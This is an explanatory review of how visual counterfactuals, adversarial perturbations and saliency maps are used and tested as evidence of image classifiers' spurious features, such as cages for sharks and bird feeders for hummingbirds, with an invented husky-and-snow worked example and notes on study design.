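T is a number below zero, so the first term pushes the classifier to another answer. λ sets how heavily changes to the photograph are penalised. For a counterfactual towards a chosen class, such as "smiling", that class's score replaces the highest other score, and the formula becomes a targeted attack.

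Searching for a visual counterfactual is mathematically the same as searching for an adversarial perturbation, although the two can differ in which changes count as small. If size is measured only by L2 length, the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer is usually faint static, because many tiny changes that match the classifier's weights add up. A readable counterfactual therefore needs a different measure of size, a different classifier or a limit on which images are allowed.

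### Limiting the change inside the network

Elliott and colleagues change the cost. They point out that every layer of a deep network can enlarge a small change. If 14 layers each enlarge it by half, it grows nearly 300-fold (1.5¹⁴ ≈ 292), and an ordinary attack looks for exactly the changes that grow like this. They therefore add a third term to the objective:

λ′ · Σₗ ‖C⁽ˡ⁾(x′) − C⁽ˡ⁾(x)‖₂²

where C⁽ˡ⁾(x) is the activity in layer l. This is equivalent to requiring that the internal activity stays within a certain distance of the original's, a region they call the perceptual ball.

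Suppose two edits to a photograph of a butterfly both change the answer. One is static with an L2 size of 1 that changes the internal activity by 50. The other alters the butterfly's wings, with an L2 size of 10, and changes the internal activity by 5. If only the pixels count, the static costs 1 and the wings cost 100, so the attack chooses the static. If internal changes count equally, the static costs 1 + 2,500 and the wings cost 100 + 25, so the attack chooses the wings. (Elliott and colleagues give the internal changes 10,000 times as much weight as the pixels.)

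With this term, the perturbations of a VGG-19 network were concentrated on objects, with little change to the background, but they were still too faint to see. Elliott and colleagues display them as a blurred map of how much each pixel changed, which shows an inspector where the edit is but not what it depicts. If an edit turned a cat into a tiger, the map would mark the fur without showing whether it turned orange or gained stripes.

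They tested the maps on standard benchmarks, not with people. In one benchmark, a program drew a box around the marked region and counted a miss if the box did not match the object's true position closely enough. The new maps missed 43% of the time, compared with 46% without the extra term and between 44% and 52% for ten other methods. In another, the most strongly marked point fell on the right object 85.1% of the time, compared with 81.2% without the extra term and 88.0% for the best other method.

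Both benchmarks score a map on how well it marks the object, so they are a poor measure of whether it helps people find spurious features. If a classifier recognised butterflies by the flowers they sit on, a good map would mark the flowers and get a low score. Elliott and colleagues' method marked the legs of a person behind a lawnmower, which they count as a localisation error. It may be one, but the classifier may instead have learned to use legs as evidence of a lawnmower.

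### Making the change visible

A robust classifier gives larger and more readable changes because it has been trained to ignore faint noise. Boreiko and colleagues, in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022), combine such a classifier with a limit on the L1.5 size of the edit, which is (Σ|δ|^1.5)^(2/3) for an edit δ. Changing 100 values by 0.1 and changing 10,000 values by 0.01 both have an L2 size of 1, but their L1.5 sizes are about 2.2 and 4.6. The L1.5 limit therefore favours changing a small area over tinting the whole photograph.

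For classifiers that are not robust, *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) uses a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture in many small steps. The method adds some noise to the photograph, then the diffusion model removes it while the classifier's gradient steers each step towards the target class. The diffusion model keeps the result looking natural. A robust classifier also helps to steer, because the ordinary classifier's gradient alone would tend to produce static.

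Delzer and Bender use a newer method, SCE, which also follows the gradient through a diffusion model. Even natural-looking images can contain small quirks that mislead a classifier, so SCE first trains a copy of the classifier with smoother gradients and follows the copy's gradients instead. It also makes several counterfactuals for each photograph. Each should alter only one feature, and the next has to alter a different one.

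All these aids, including generators and reference photographs, can add things to the picture that do not come from the inspected classifier. If a diffusion model has learned that sharks and cages go together, it may add a cage whenever the classifier guides it towards a shark. The inspector can run the original classifier on the finished picture to confirm that its prediction has changed, but has to add the cage alone to find out whether the cage is responsible.

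### Cages and watermarks

Visual counterfactuals have helped researchers find flaws in classifiers. When Boreiko and colleagues edited photographs towards "white shark", the method often added bars like those of a diving cage. They remark that adding bars was easier than turning part of the photograph into a shark. Edits towards the apple class "Granny Smith" added marks that looked like text. In both cases they found a likely cause in the training data, where many shark photographs show cages and many apple photographs carry an iStockphoto watermark.

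A counterfactual can add cage bars to a photograph that has no cage, which a heatmap, or saliency map, cannot do. Someone who browsed the training photographs might have noticed the cages, but would not have known whether the classifier used them. From the counterfactual, people could guess that it did, which they could not readily have done from the other displays. The training photographs make this guess plausible, but they don't establish that a cage without a shark is enough for the classifier to answer "white shark".

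Augustin and colleagues then repeated the edits with two networks that had no adversarial training, a Swin transformer and a ConvNeXt. They found similar spurious features for "white shark" and "tench", a fish, and new ones for "bee" and "tiger cat". The text for "Granny Smith" did not appear. They suggest that training first on a much larger collection of images may have removed this association, but say this needs more analysis.

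This illustrates the problem with robust substitutes. An inspector who examined the robust network instead of the Swin transformer would have been right to suspect cages and probably wrong to suspect watermarks. The substitute in the earlier X-ray example hid a fault, whereas this one would have suggested a fault that the deployed network may not have.

### Salient ImageNet

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, searched for spurious features more systematically, using units in the last layer before the class scores of a robust ResNet-50. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they chose the five units that contributed most to the class score, which gave 1,160 class-unit pairs. They calculated a unit's contribution by multiplying its average activity on images of the class by its weight in that score.

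Workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, saw three displays for each pair: the five photographs that most activate the unit, heatmaps of those photographs, and a "feature attack". The feature attack alters a photograph to make the unit respond more strongly, which exaggerates whatever the unit detects. It uses the same kind of computation as a counterfactual, but it increases one unit's activity and need not change the class.

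Singla and Feizi give an example in which the feature attack adds to what the heatmap shows. The heatmap for one unit covered both a cougar and some wires in front of it, and the feature attack exaggerated the wires. In another example, the heatmap alone was enough because it marked only the ground. The attack is thus most helpful when two candidate features overlap or lie close together.

Five workers judged each pair and said whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or background. By majority vote, they labelled 160 of the 1,160 features spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five features were spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extends the search to the other 768 classes, bringing the total to 630 spurious features in 357 classes.

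The workers saw all three displays together, so their answers don't show how much the feature attack helped. Photographs and heatmaps might have been enough for most units. The researchers had also already chosen the units, and the workers only had to classify what each one showed, which is a different task from finding a fault without help.

To test whether the features matter, Singla and Feizi added noise to the marked regions and measured the change in an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy. For "drake", a male duck, the network classified 95.4% of the clean photographs correctly. Noise on any of the spurious features, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on core features such as the bird's head lowered it by at most 4.6 points. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on one such feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than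 noise on some core feature did.

The region the workers called spurious therefore affects an ordinary network, not only the robust one that supplied the pictures. Larger regions receive more noise, but the researchers found similar trends when they roughly equalized the average amount of noise. The test can't show whether water alone would lead the network to answer "drake". A network might need both the bird and the water, in which case it would make errors on ducks in a meadow but not on empty ponds.

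### Bird feeders without birds

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for features that are sufficient on their own, which they call harmful. They also began with a robust ResNet-50. Its score for a class is a weighted sum over 2,048 units, and they used principal component analysis, which finds the main ways in which measurements vary together, to rewrite it as

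score of class k = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant

Each α is the contribution of one component, and a component often corresponds to a subgroup of the training photographs. For "hummingbird", one component responds to bird feeders, which are clearly visible in about 15% of the training photographs.

For each of the 128 components that vary most, Neuhaus and colleagues started with a plain grey image and changed it to maximise that component's contribution, keeping the change within an L2 size of 30. For each class, they kept the ten pictures that the network assigned to that class with the highest confidence. A machine learning researcher then looked at each picture alongside five training photographs and their heatmaps, and marked the component as spurious if all of them pointed to something other than the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. After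 a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

Neuhaus and colleagues say that the training photographs would in principle have been enough to identify the features, but they found the generated picture most useful for judging how harmful a feature is. The photographs for the feeder component all show hummingbirds, so they cannot show what the network would predict without a bird. The generated picture shows a feeder and no bird, so a high confidence in "hummingbird" suggests that the feeder is enough to produce that prediction.

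A generated picture might still contain some pattern that people miss, so the researchers looked for real photographs that show the feature but not the class. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled photographs of feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird". Some of these photographs showed bees on the feeder, and "bee" is also an ImageNet class. This is stronger confirmation than the noise test because the classifiers make the mistake on unaltered photographs. The copy/paste test is similar, but its pasting could confuse the classifier.

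The researchers used the components to help find these photographs, so the examples prove that the mistake happens but not how often it happens with feeders in general. Most of the features affected other classifiers too, which suggests that the features come from the training photographs. If a fault exists only in one deployed network, a search that starts with another network would not find it.

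The researchers also used the component to correct the classifier, subtracting its contribution to the class score whenever that contribution was positive. Suppose a photograph of a bee on a feeder scores 9 for "bee" and 12 for "hummingbird", with 5 of the 12 coming from the feeder component. Subtracting those 5 lowers the "hummingbird" score to 7, so the classifier predicts "bee". The correction reduced reliance on spurious features without retraining the network and with hardly any loss of accuracy on ordinary test images.

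### A network in place of the expert

Delzer and Bender compared five methods for correcting classifiers that rely on a spurious feature. One of them, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), uses visual counterfactuals. It makes four for each photograph, and a teacher judges which class each edited picture really shows. For example, if a bolder watermark changes the classifier's answer to "smiling" but the teacher judges the face "not smiling", CFKD adds the picture to the training set with the teacher's label. It then adjusts the classifier's last layer.

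Most of the datasets were small and heavily biased. In one version of the smiling data, 98% of the smiling faces had a bold watermark and 98% of the others had a faint one. The uncorrected classifier was 94.0% accurate on validation photographs with the same bias. Its accuracy was 51.3% when all four combinations of expression and watermark were equally common, which is about what a classifier relying only on the watermark would get.

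The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and spurious feature. For each dataset, it compares CFKD with whichever of the other four methods did best. Those methods received correct labels for the spurious feature, which CFKD does not need.

| Dataset (spurious feature) | Uncorrected (%) | Best other method (%) | CFKD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
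| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, symmetric (watermark) | 51.3 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Blond hair, symmetric (gender) | 72.7 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Tumour tissue, symmetric (colour cast of the hospital) | 55.3 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Tumour tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 | 75.4 |
| Ovarian follicles (size) | 72.5 | 82.7 | 83.9 |

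In the symmetric versions, the spurious feature is associated with one class and its absence with the other. In the asymmetric versions, the feature is rare in one class and present in about half of the examples in the other. The bias in the follicle data arose naturally.

CFKD was best on six of the nine datasets, though Bender, one of the study's two authors, also helped develop CFKD. The results show that the counterfactuals contain information about the fault, but they do not show that people could find it, because the teacher was another network, trained on balanced data. That network receives every pixel and may respond to changes that a person would not notice. It also only has to classify the image, whereas an inspector wants to know which feature the classifier relied on.

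CFKD brought no improvement on the asymmetric tumour data, so Delzer and Bender looked at the counterfactuals to find out why. Some edits changed the structure of the cells and others mainly the colour, and the pictures looked plausible. Delzer and Bender could not tell what was wrong, partly because judging such images takes a pathologist's knowledge. This suggests that an inspector needs to know what a correct image should look like, although two people looking at one failure is not a controlled test.

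Some evidence also shows what heatmaps miss. To label the spurious features without inspecting every photograph, Delzer and Bender used SpRAy, which arranges photographs by the similarity of their heatmaps. Automatic grouping almost never gave usable labels, so they marked out the groups by hand on plots of the arrangement. This worked well for background brightness but gave no usable labels for gender in the blond hair data. In the worst case with usable labels, only 20% of the labels in one small group were correct. Heatmaps are least informative when two features occupy the same pixels, as a tissue sample's colour and its cells do. A counterfactual can in principle separate the two by changing the colour and leaving the cells as they are.

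### Ratings of explanations

Studies that do ask people often ask for an opinion. For example, Carnemolla and colleagues asked 100 Mechanical Turk workers to rate, from 1 to 5, reports written by *DEXTER*, a method that finds words for what a classifier responds to. The reports covered two classifiers that the team had trained to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties. In one classifier's training data, most of the younger people were men and most of the older people were women. The other classifier's training data had equal numbers of men and women in both age groups.

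The reports on the biased classifier got average ratings of 4.20 and 4.10, and those on the balanced one got 3.89 and 3.88. But each question stated whether the classifier had a gender bias and asked how accurately the report identified its presence or absence, so the workers didn't have to detect the bias themselves. One report on the balanced classifier states that the class is not inherently biased, and then mentions possible biases in facial expression. A reader who already knows the right answer can easily find a sentence that supports it.

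The study would test people's performance if it hid the answer and asked them which classifier was biased, with 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Neither the written justifications it required from workers nor the ratings by a language model replace such a test. Carnemolla and colleagues describe the language model's ratings as statistically equivalent to the human ratings within half a point, but for one report on the balanced classifier, the language model's average was 4.80 and the workers' was 3.89.

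The earlier check, which added each report's main visual cue to the image prompt, is more informative. Over 30 ImageNet classes, the classifier assigned an average of 65% of images to the class when the prompt contained only the class name, and 81% when the cue was added. For "hockey puck", the share rose from 0% to 79%. For "rifle", the cue was people in dark clothing, and adding it lowered the share by 17 percentage points. The cues are therefore mostly faithful, at least for generated images, but this does not show whether reading the report would help someone make better decisions.

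### Tests of what people learn

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) ran a controlled comparison with 240 participants. They generated pictures of simple artificial animals so they could control which attributes were biased and measure how much each one affected the classifier. Participants had to work out which attributes were relevant to its predictions. Some saw counterfactuals, and others saw a concept-based explanation, which uses groups of example images to illustrate the patterns a network has learned. A baseline group saw only pictures and the classifier's predictions for them.

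The baseline, in which people compared ordinary inputs and outputs, did better than the concept-based explanation and about as well as the counterfactuals, although counterfactuals helped people identify some attributes more accurately. This fits the remark by Neuhaus and colleagues that training photographs would in principle have been enough to identify their spurious features.

The artificial animals may have favoured the baseline. They differ in only a few attributes, so a careful viewer can compare pictures and notice which attribute goes with which prediction. Real photographs differ in many more ways, so a counterfactual that changes one thing at a time could save much more work. But good counterfactuals are also harder to make for real photographs. A comparison on ImageNet would need spurious features already confirmed on unaltered photographs, like the bird feeder, and a group that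 sees only photographs and predictions.

Medical readers must instead decide whether to trust a particular prediction. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, showed two radiologists 240 positive predictions by chest X-ray classifiers, half of them wrong. The explanation was either a conventional heatmap or a counterfactual, made by shifting the X-ray's compressed code in an autoencoder until the prediction changed. The radiologists rated their confidence in each prediction on a five-point scale.

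Compared with heatmaps, counterfactuals raised confidence in correct predictions by an average of 0.15 points (SD = 0.95, p = 0.01) and in wrong predictions by 0.04 points (SD = 1.06, p = 0.57). Only the increase for correct predictions was statistically significant.

The difference between the two increases, 0.11 points, is only weak evidence that counterfactuals helped the radiologists tell right from wrong predictions. If both radiologists rated all 240 predictions and the ratings were independent, the standard error of this difference is about 0.09, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large almost a quarter of the time. Radiologists also need explanations that lower their confidence when the classifier is wrong, and on average the counterfactuals did not do that.

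## How should a perturbation picture be judged as evidence?

Researchers have scored pictures by how often they fool a network, how well they mark an object, how people rate them and how often people identify a planted trigger. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, ask that the evaluation match the claim, and describe three levels of evaluation. In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified version of the task, often without special training. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and measures a property that stands in for the explanation's quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this last level suits methods that are still immature, and properties already validated in experiments with people.

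Most of the evidence about recognisable perturbations comes from the two simpler levels. In the survey of planted triggers, people did a simplified task, and checks that randomise a network's weights involve no people. The radiologists came closest to a real task, but they rated their confidence in a classifier rather than using it to make diagnoses.

### A test for each claim

| Claim about the picture | Test | Comparison it needs |
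|---|---|---|
| It is recognisable | People name the content in their own words | Names that people give to noise displayed in the same way |
| The visible part causes errors | Remove that part, or add it alone, and count the errors | An equally large change without the visible shape |
| It is faithful | Recompute the picture for other networks and for random weights, then try the named feature in new photographs | A network that does not use the feature |
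| It is useful | People do the inspection task with the picture | People who do it with photographs and predictions only |

Letting people name what they see avoids leading them with options, but raters must then decide whether "frost" counts as "snow", and they should do so without knowing which picture the answer describes. The comparison with noise matters because people give some answers often, whatever the picture shows. If 20% of people see fur in any mottled picture, 25% seeing fur in a particular perturbation means little.

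Removing the visible part of a perturbation and adding that part alone can give different results, so both tests are worth running. Suppose a classifier changes its answer when its score moves by at least 1, and a perturbation consists of a visible shape and some static. If each moves the score by 0.6, removing the shape restores the right answer, but the shape alone causes no error. If each moves the score by 1.2, the shape alone causes an error, but removing it doesn't restore the right answer because the static is also enough to cause the error. An inspector who only added the shape in the first case, or only removed it in the second, could conclude that the shape doesn't matter.

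### Would a fault change the picture?

A picture can reveal a fault only if it differs from the picture that a normal network would give. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested this with 24 abnormal ResNet-50 networks and 12 normal ones, which differed from each other only in the random numbers used in training. For each photograph they calculated

A = (average distance from the inspected network's picture to the 12 normal ones) ÷ (average distance between the normal ones)

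The distance measures how different two images are and agrees fairly well with human judgements. If the normal networks' pictures differ from each other by 0.20 on average, and the inspected network's picture differs from them by 0.30, the score is 1.5. A method detects an abnormal network if its average score over 50 photographs is higher than that of every normal network. By this rule, a thirteenth normal network would cause a false alarm about one time in 13.

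The table shows how many abnormal networks each method detected. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph. A caricature is a synthetic image that exaggerates a layer's response to the photograph. A fifth method, Guided Grad-CAM, had the same results as Grad-CAM.

| What was abnormal | Networks | Guided Backprop | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
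|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Training images in altered styles | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial training | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Planted trigger | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Class number printed on training images | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| One class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The methods mostly detected changes that affect a network's behaviour on all photographs. An inspector can usually notice such changes without a picture, because they also lower the network's ordinary accuracy. The methods often missed faults that affect only some photographs, and no method was best for both planted triggers and printed class numbers.

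The 50 photographs did not contain the triggers. When Denain and Steinhardt added a trigger to photographs, the four methods that mark pixels scored the altered photographs higher than ordinary ones at least 94% of the time. An inspector with only ordinary photographs may therefore see nothing unusual in a network with a serious fault.

Denain and Steinhardt designed the test to be easier than inspecting real networks, which also differ in design and training settings. They therefore treat a failure as strong evidence against a method and a success as only weak evidence for it. They did not test adversarial perturbations. Testing them would take care, because repeated attacks on one network give very different perturbations, and this variation could hide the differences between networks. An inspector could average the perturbations from many runs on each network before comparing the networks.

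The row for adversarial training is another reason to be wary of robust substitutes. Pictures from an adversarially trained network usually differed more from ordinary networks' pictures than the ordinary networks' pictures differed from each other.

### Do people use what the picture shows?

A fault can be visible in a picture without changing anyone's decision. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network correctly classified 97% of test backgrounds that contained no animal, so it had learned the backgrounds. Saliency maps for this network correctly marked the background.

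The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, a classifier's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. With two kinds of map, the median rating was 4 for a normal classifier and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With a third kind, Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most people noticed that the maps for the classifier that relied on backgrounds did not mark what they expected, but some still recommended it.

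The testers more firmly rejected other faulty classifiers, such as one with its last layer reset to random values, but said this was mainly because the predicted labels were wrong. The maps seem to have added little when the labels already revealed the fault, and they didn't help enough when the labels looked right. But everyone saw maps, so we can't tell from the study how people would have rated the classifiers from photographs and labels alone. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people may rely less on labels in tasks they know nothing about.

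A better-known experiment, reported in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), found a large benefit from showing people explanations. The researchers trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Twelve students mentioned snow as something the classifier might use, and ten trusted the classifier. After the students saw the same photographs with explanations that marked the important regions, 25 mentioned snow and three trusted the classifier.

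All the students saw the explanations second, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the photographs and answering the same questions a second time. A control group that saw the photographs twice without explanations would have shown how much.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) avoided the problem by giving each condition its own group of about 30 people. Participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs, and did this three times. They saw explanations only while studying, because an explanation displayed during the test could give away the answer, as a targeted perturbation that draws tiger stripes on a cat would. One control group saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of the photograph without using the classifier.

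The three tasks used a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, a classifier of leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape, and an ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds.

| Pictures seen while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
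| Uninformative maps | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Input gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Some maps clearly helped with the huskies and the leaves, but none of the six methods that Colin and colleagues tested significantly helped with the foxes. Fel concludes in his thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, that such maps are good enough to find biases in simple settings but of little use in complex ones.

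Colin and colleagues also conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, because the uninformative maps lowered scores on two of the three tasks. The evidence for this is weak, because the drops were 3.0 and 3.8 percentage points. Each group gave about 630 answers, so even if these were independent, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of nearly 3 points. The uninformative maps are still a valuable control, since any extra picture might make people pay closer attention, and a method should have to beat that effect too.

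They also checked whether a common measure of faithfulness predicts which maps help people. It measures how much the class score falls when the pixels that a map marks as most important are removed. Maps that did well on this measure were no more useful to people, and perhaps slightly less. So an automatic score of this kind cannot replace a test with people. Faithfulness still matters, because an unfaithful picture can persuade people of something false.

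Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps failed on the foxes because they marked similar-looking regions in both species without showing what mattered in those regions. A perturbation could in principle show this, but they tested only maps.

### Display and trust

People can judge the same numbers differently when the display changes. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) showed 90 people screens with nine versions of one saliency map, each with different settings, and asked them to select those that captured the object in a photograph. One group saw heatmaps, another saw contour lines and a third saw masks with a sharp cut-off.

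When the map overlapped the object poorly, the type of display made little difference to whether people accepted it. As the overlap improved, acceptance rose faster for heatmaps and contours than for masks. In the study's statistical model, an increase of 0.25 in overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, added about two accepted versions out of nine for heatmaps and about one for masks. People were also more tolerant of maps that covered too large an area than of maps that covered too small an area.

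A perturbation can be displayed in many ways, and someone who adjusts the settings until an object appears has partly chosen the result. The inspector should fix the display settings before looking at the picture of interest, and use the same settings to display noise and perturbations from other networks.

Asking people whether they understood or trusted the classifier doesn't reliably show whether a perturbation picture helped them inspect it. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) studied explanations of a model that recommended loans to men more readily than to women. Among about 440 people who saw six common displays, those who understood the model better tended to trust it less (r = −0.28), apparently because they noticed the bias more often. People's ratings of their own understanding accounted for only about 11% of the variation in their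 test scores (r = 0.33).

With a faulty classifier, lower trust can thus be a sign that the explanation worked. An explanation can also fail by raising trust in such a classifier. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts that every Black man will fail the American bar exam and everyone else will pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than a model that predicts a pass for everyone.

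Each of the study's 83 participants saw the same eight predictions. One group got only the candidate's profile and basic information about where the model came from. A second also got accuracy figures, and a third got those plus graphs and descriptions of similar candidates. All of this information was true, but none of it revealed how the model decided, and no participant fully worked that out. The group with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. It also trusted the model more than the group with the least information did.

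Neither study used images, so these effects may differ in size for images. But a sharp picture of a dog from a dog classifier resembles Correll and colleagues' extra graphs, because it can be accurate and impressive without revealing the classifier's faults. A test of perturbations should therefore include both sound and faulty classifiers, and count how often people accept the sound ones and reject the faulty ones.

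### An invented case: huskies and snow

In this invented example, an inspector examines a network that sometimes labels huskies as wolves. Targeted perturbations that change the label from "husky" to "wolf" have pale speckles along the bottom, which look like snow to the inspector. The speckles appear in most of 20 runs from different random starting points.

The inspector guesses that snow on the ground makes the network output "wolf". Before testing this, the inspector asks 30 people who know nothing about the network to describe the picture, and 17 mention snow or frost. Only two of another 30 people mention either when shown perturbations from a copy of the network with random weights, so the picture is recognisable. Adding only the speckles to 100 husky photographs changes the output to "wolf" for 55 of them. Speckles of the same strength with their pixels shuffled change only nine,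 so the visible pattern causes errors.

The pattern could still be a texture that merely resembles snow. The inspector writes down a prediction that, in new photographs, replacing the ground with real snow will produce at least 20 percentage points more "wolf" answers than any other replacement. The inspector then edits 200 new photographs of huskies on grass, leaving the dogs unchanged.

| Ground in the photograph | Huskies labelled as wolves (%) |
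|---|---|
| Original grass | 6 |
| Grass from another photograph | 8 |
| Sand | 11 |
| Plain surface as bright as snow | 13 |
| Snow | 41 |

Snow gives a result 28 points higher than the nearest control, so the prediction succeeds. The control with other grass rules out cutting and pasting as the main cause, and the control with a plain surface rules out brightness. As a further check, the inspector collects 100 unedited photographs of huskies in snow, and the network labels 38 of them as wolves.

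If the snow had given only 14%, the guess would have been wrong, however much the speckles looked like snow. If the plain bright surface had also given 40%, the network would have been responding to pale ground in general. In that case, trying to repair it by adding photographs of huskies in snow to the training set might not have prevented errors on pale concrete.

The photographs confirm the guess about the network, but the picture could have been right by luck. To check, the inspector computes perturbations in the same way for a second network, whose classifications hardly change when snow replaces grass. Three of 30 people see snow in the second network's perturbations. If 16 had seen it, the method would probably produce pictures of snow whatever the network relied on, so the picture would be a poor guide to the next fault.

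The inspector still doesn't know whether people needed the perturbation picture. In the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, 12 of 27 students mentioned snow after seeing only photographs and predictions. The inspector shows two groups of 100 people 20 pictures each. The first group sees 20 photographs of misclassified huskies, and 44 people name snow. The second sees ten of those photographs and ten perturbations, and 52 people name snow. A third group that read a colleague's plain description of the fault would show how high the score can go. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend explanations written by people as a baseline for this reason.

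A difference of eight people is too small to count as evidence that the perturbations helped. The baseline is strong here because the misclassified photographs contain snow. Sixt and colleagues also found such a baseline hard to beat. Perturbations would be more likely to beat it if the test photographs contained no huskies in snow, because the inspector could not then infer the fault from the errors. The inspector could repeat the comparison with such photographs.

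### How many people and how many faults?

If a share p of n people answer correctly, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). It is largest when p is one half, so with 100 people it is at most √(0.25/100) = 0.05. The difference between two separate groups of 100 has a standard error of up to √2 × 0.05 ≈ 0.07. A difference has to be about twice its standard error to be significant at the usual 5% level, which here means up to 0.14. The difference in the husky example was 0.08.

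With 100 people per group, a true difference of 0.14 would reach significance only about half the time, because chance would often make the observed difference smaller. The true difference would have to be about 0.20 to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. Detecting a difference of 0.05 just as reliably would take nearly 1,600 people per group.

These figures apply to a single fault. The survey of planted triggers had 12 faults, and averaging over them makes the scores for those faults more precise. But an inspector wants to know which method will work on the next fault, and 12 faults are a small sample for predicting that. The methods' relative success varied widely from one fault to the next, as with the fork and the strawberry.

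Suppose the true difference between two methods varies from fault to fault with a standard deviation of 0.30. With 12 faults, the average difference has a standard error of at least 0.30/√12 ≈ 0.09, however many people take part. The methods would have to differ by about 0.19 on average before we could tell which is better for faults of this kind.

Using more faults and fewer people per fault would be more efficient. Twelve faults with 100 answers each and 60 faults with 20 answers each both require 1,200 answers per method, but in this example the second design has a standard error of about 0.04, half that of the first. It requires planting 60 faults, though one network can hold several.

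Tests with more planted faults could still mislead, because those faults might all differ from natural ones in the same way. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) proposes a collection of faulty models and misleading datasets for such tests, but warns that results from current evaluations might not transfer to real use.

### Is this too much to ask of exploratory work?

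Someone trying out ideas may object that they can't run an experiment for every picture. Doshi-Velez and Kim recognise that studies with people take time, money and ethical approval.

Simple tests with people cost less than the objection implies. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at about $50. Studies that need expert users or faults that take weeks to plant cost far more, so this figure can't be used to estimate the cost of a study with radiologists.

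Different uses of a perturbation picture need different amounts of evidence. An inspector who only wants an idea to test doesn't have to prove that the picture is recognisable to others, or even that it is faithful to the classifier. For example, the idea that snow affects the classification could have come from a perturbation, a misclassified photograph or a conversation. Testing it on new photographs takes some image editing and no participants, and the result is equally valid wherever the idea came from.

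The value of perturbation pictures as a source of ideas about a classifier's faults depends partly on how often those ideas are right. Suppose each idea takes an hour to check. If one in ten ideas from perturbations is right, finding a fault takes ten hours on average, compared with four hours if one in four ideas from misclassified photographs is right. An inspector can record the hours spent and faults found for each source during ordinary work, with almost no extra effort, and switch to whichever source leads to more faults per hour.

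The same leniency can't apply when an inspector sees nothing suspicious and wants to approve the classifier. The inspector then has no guess to test on new photographs, so the approval depends entirely on the method's ability to reveal faults. In a test designed to be easy, all five methods failed to detect Denain and Steinhardt's missing classes and blurred faces.
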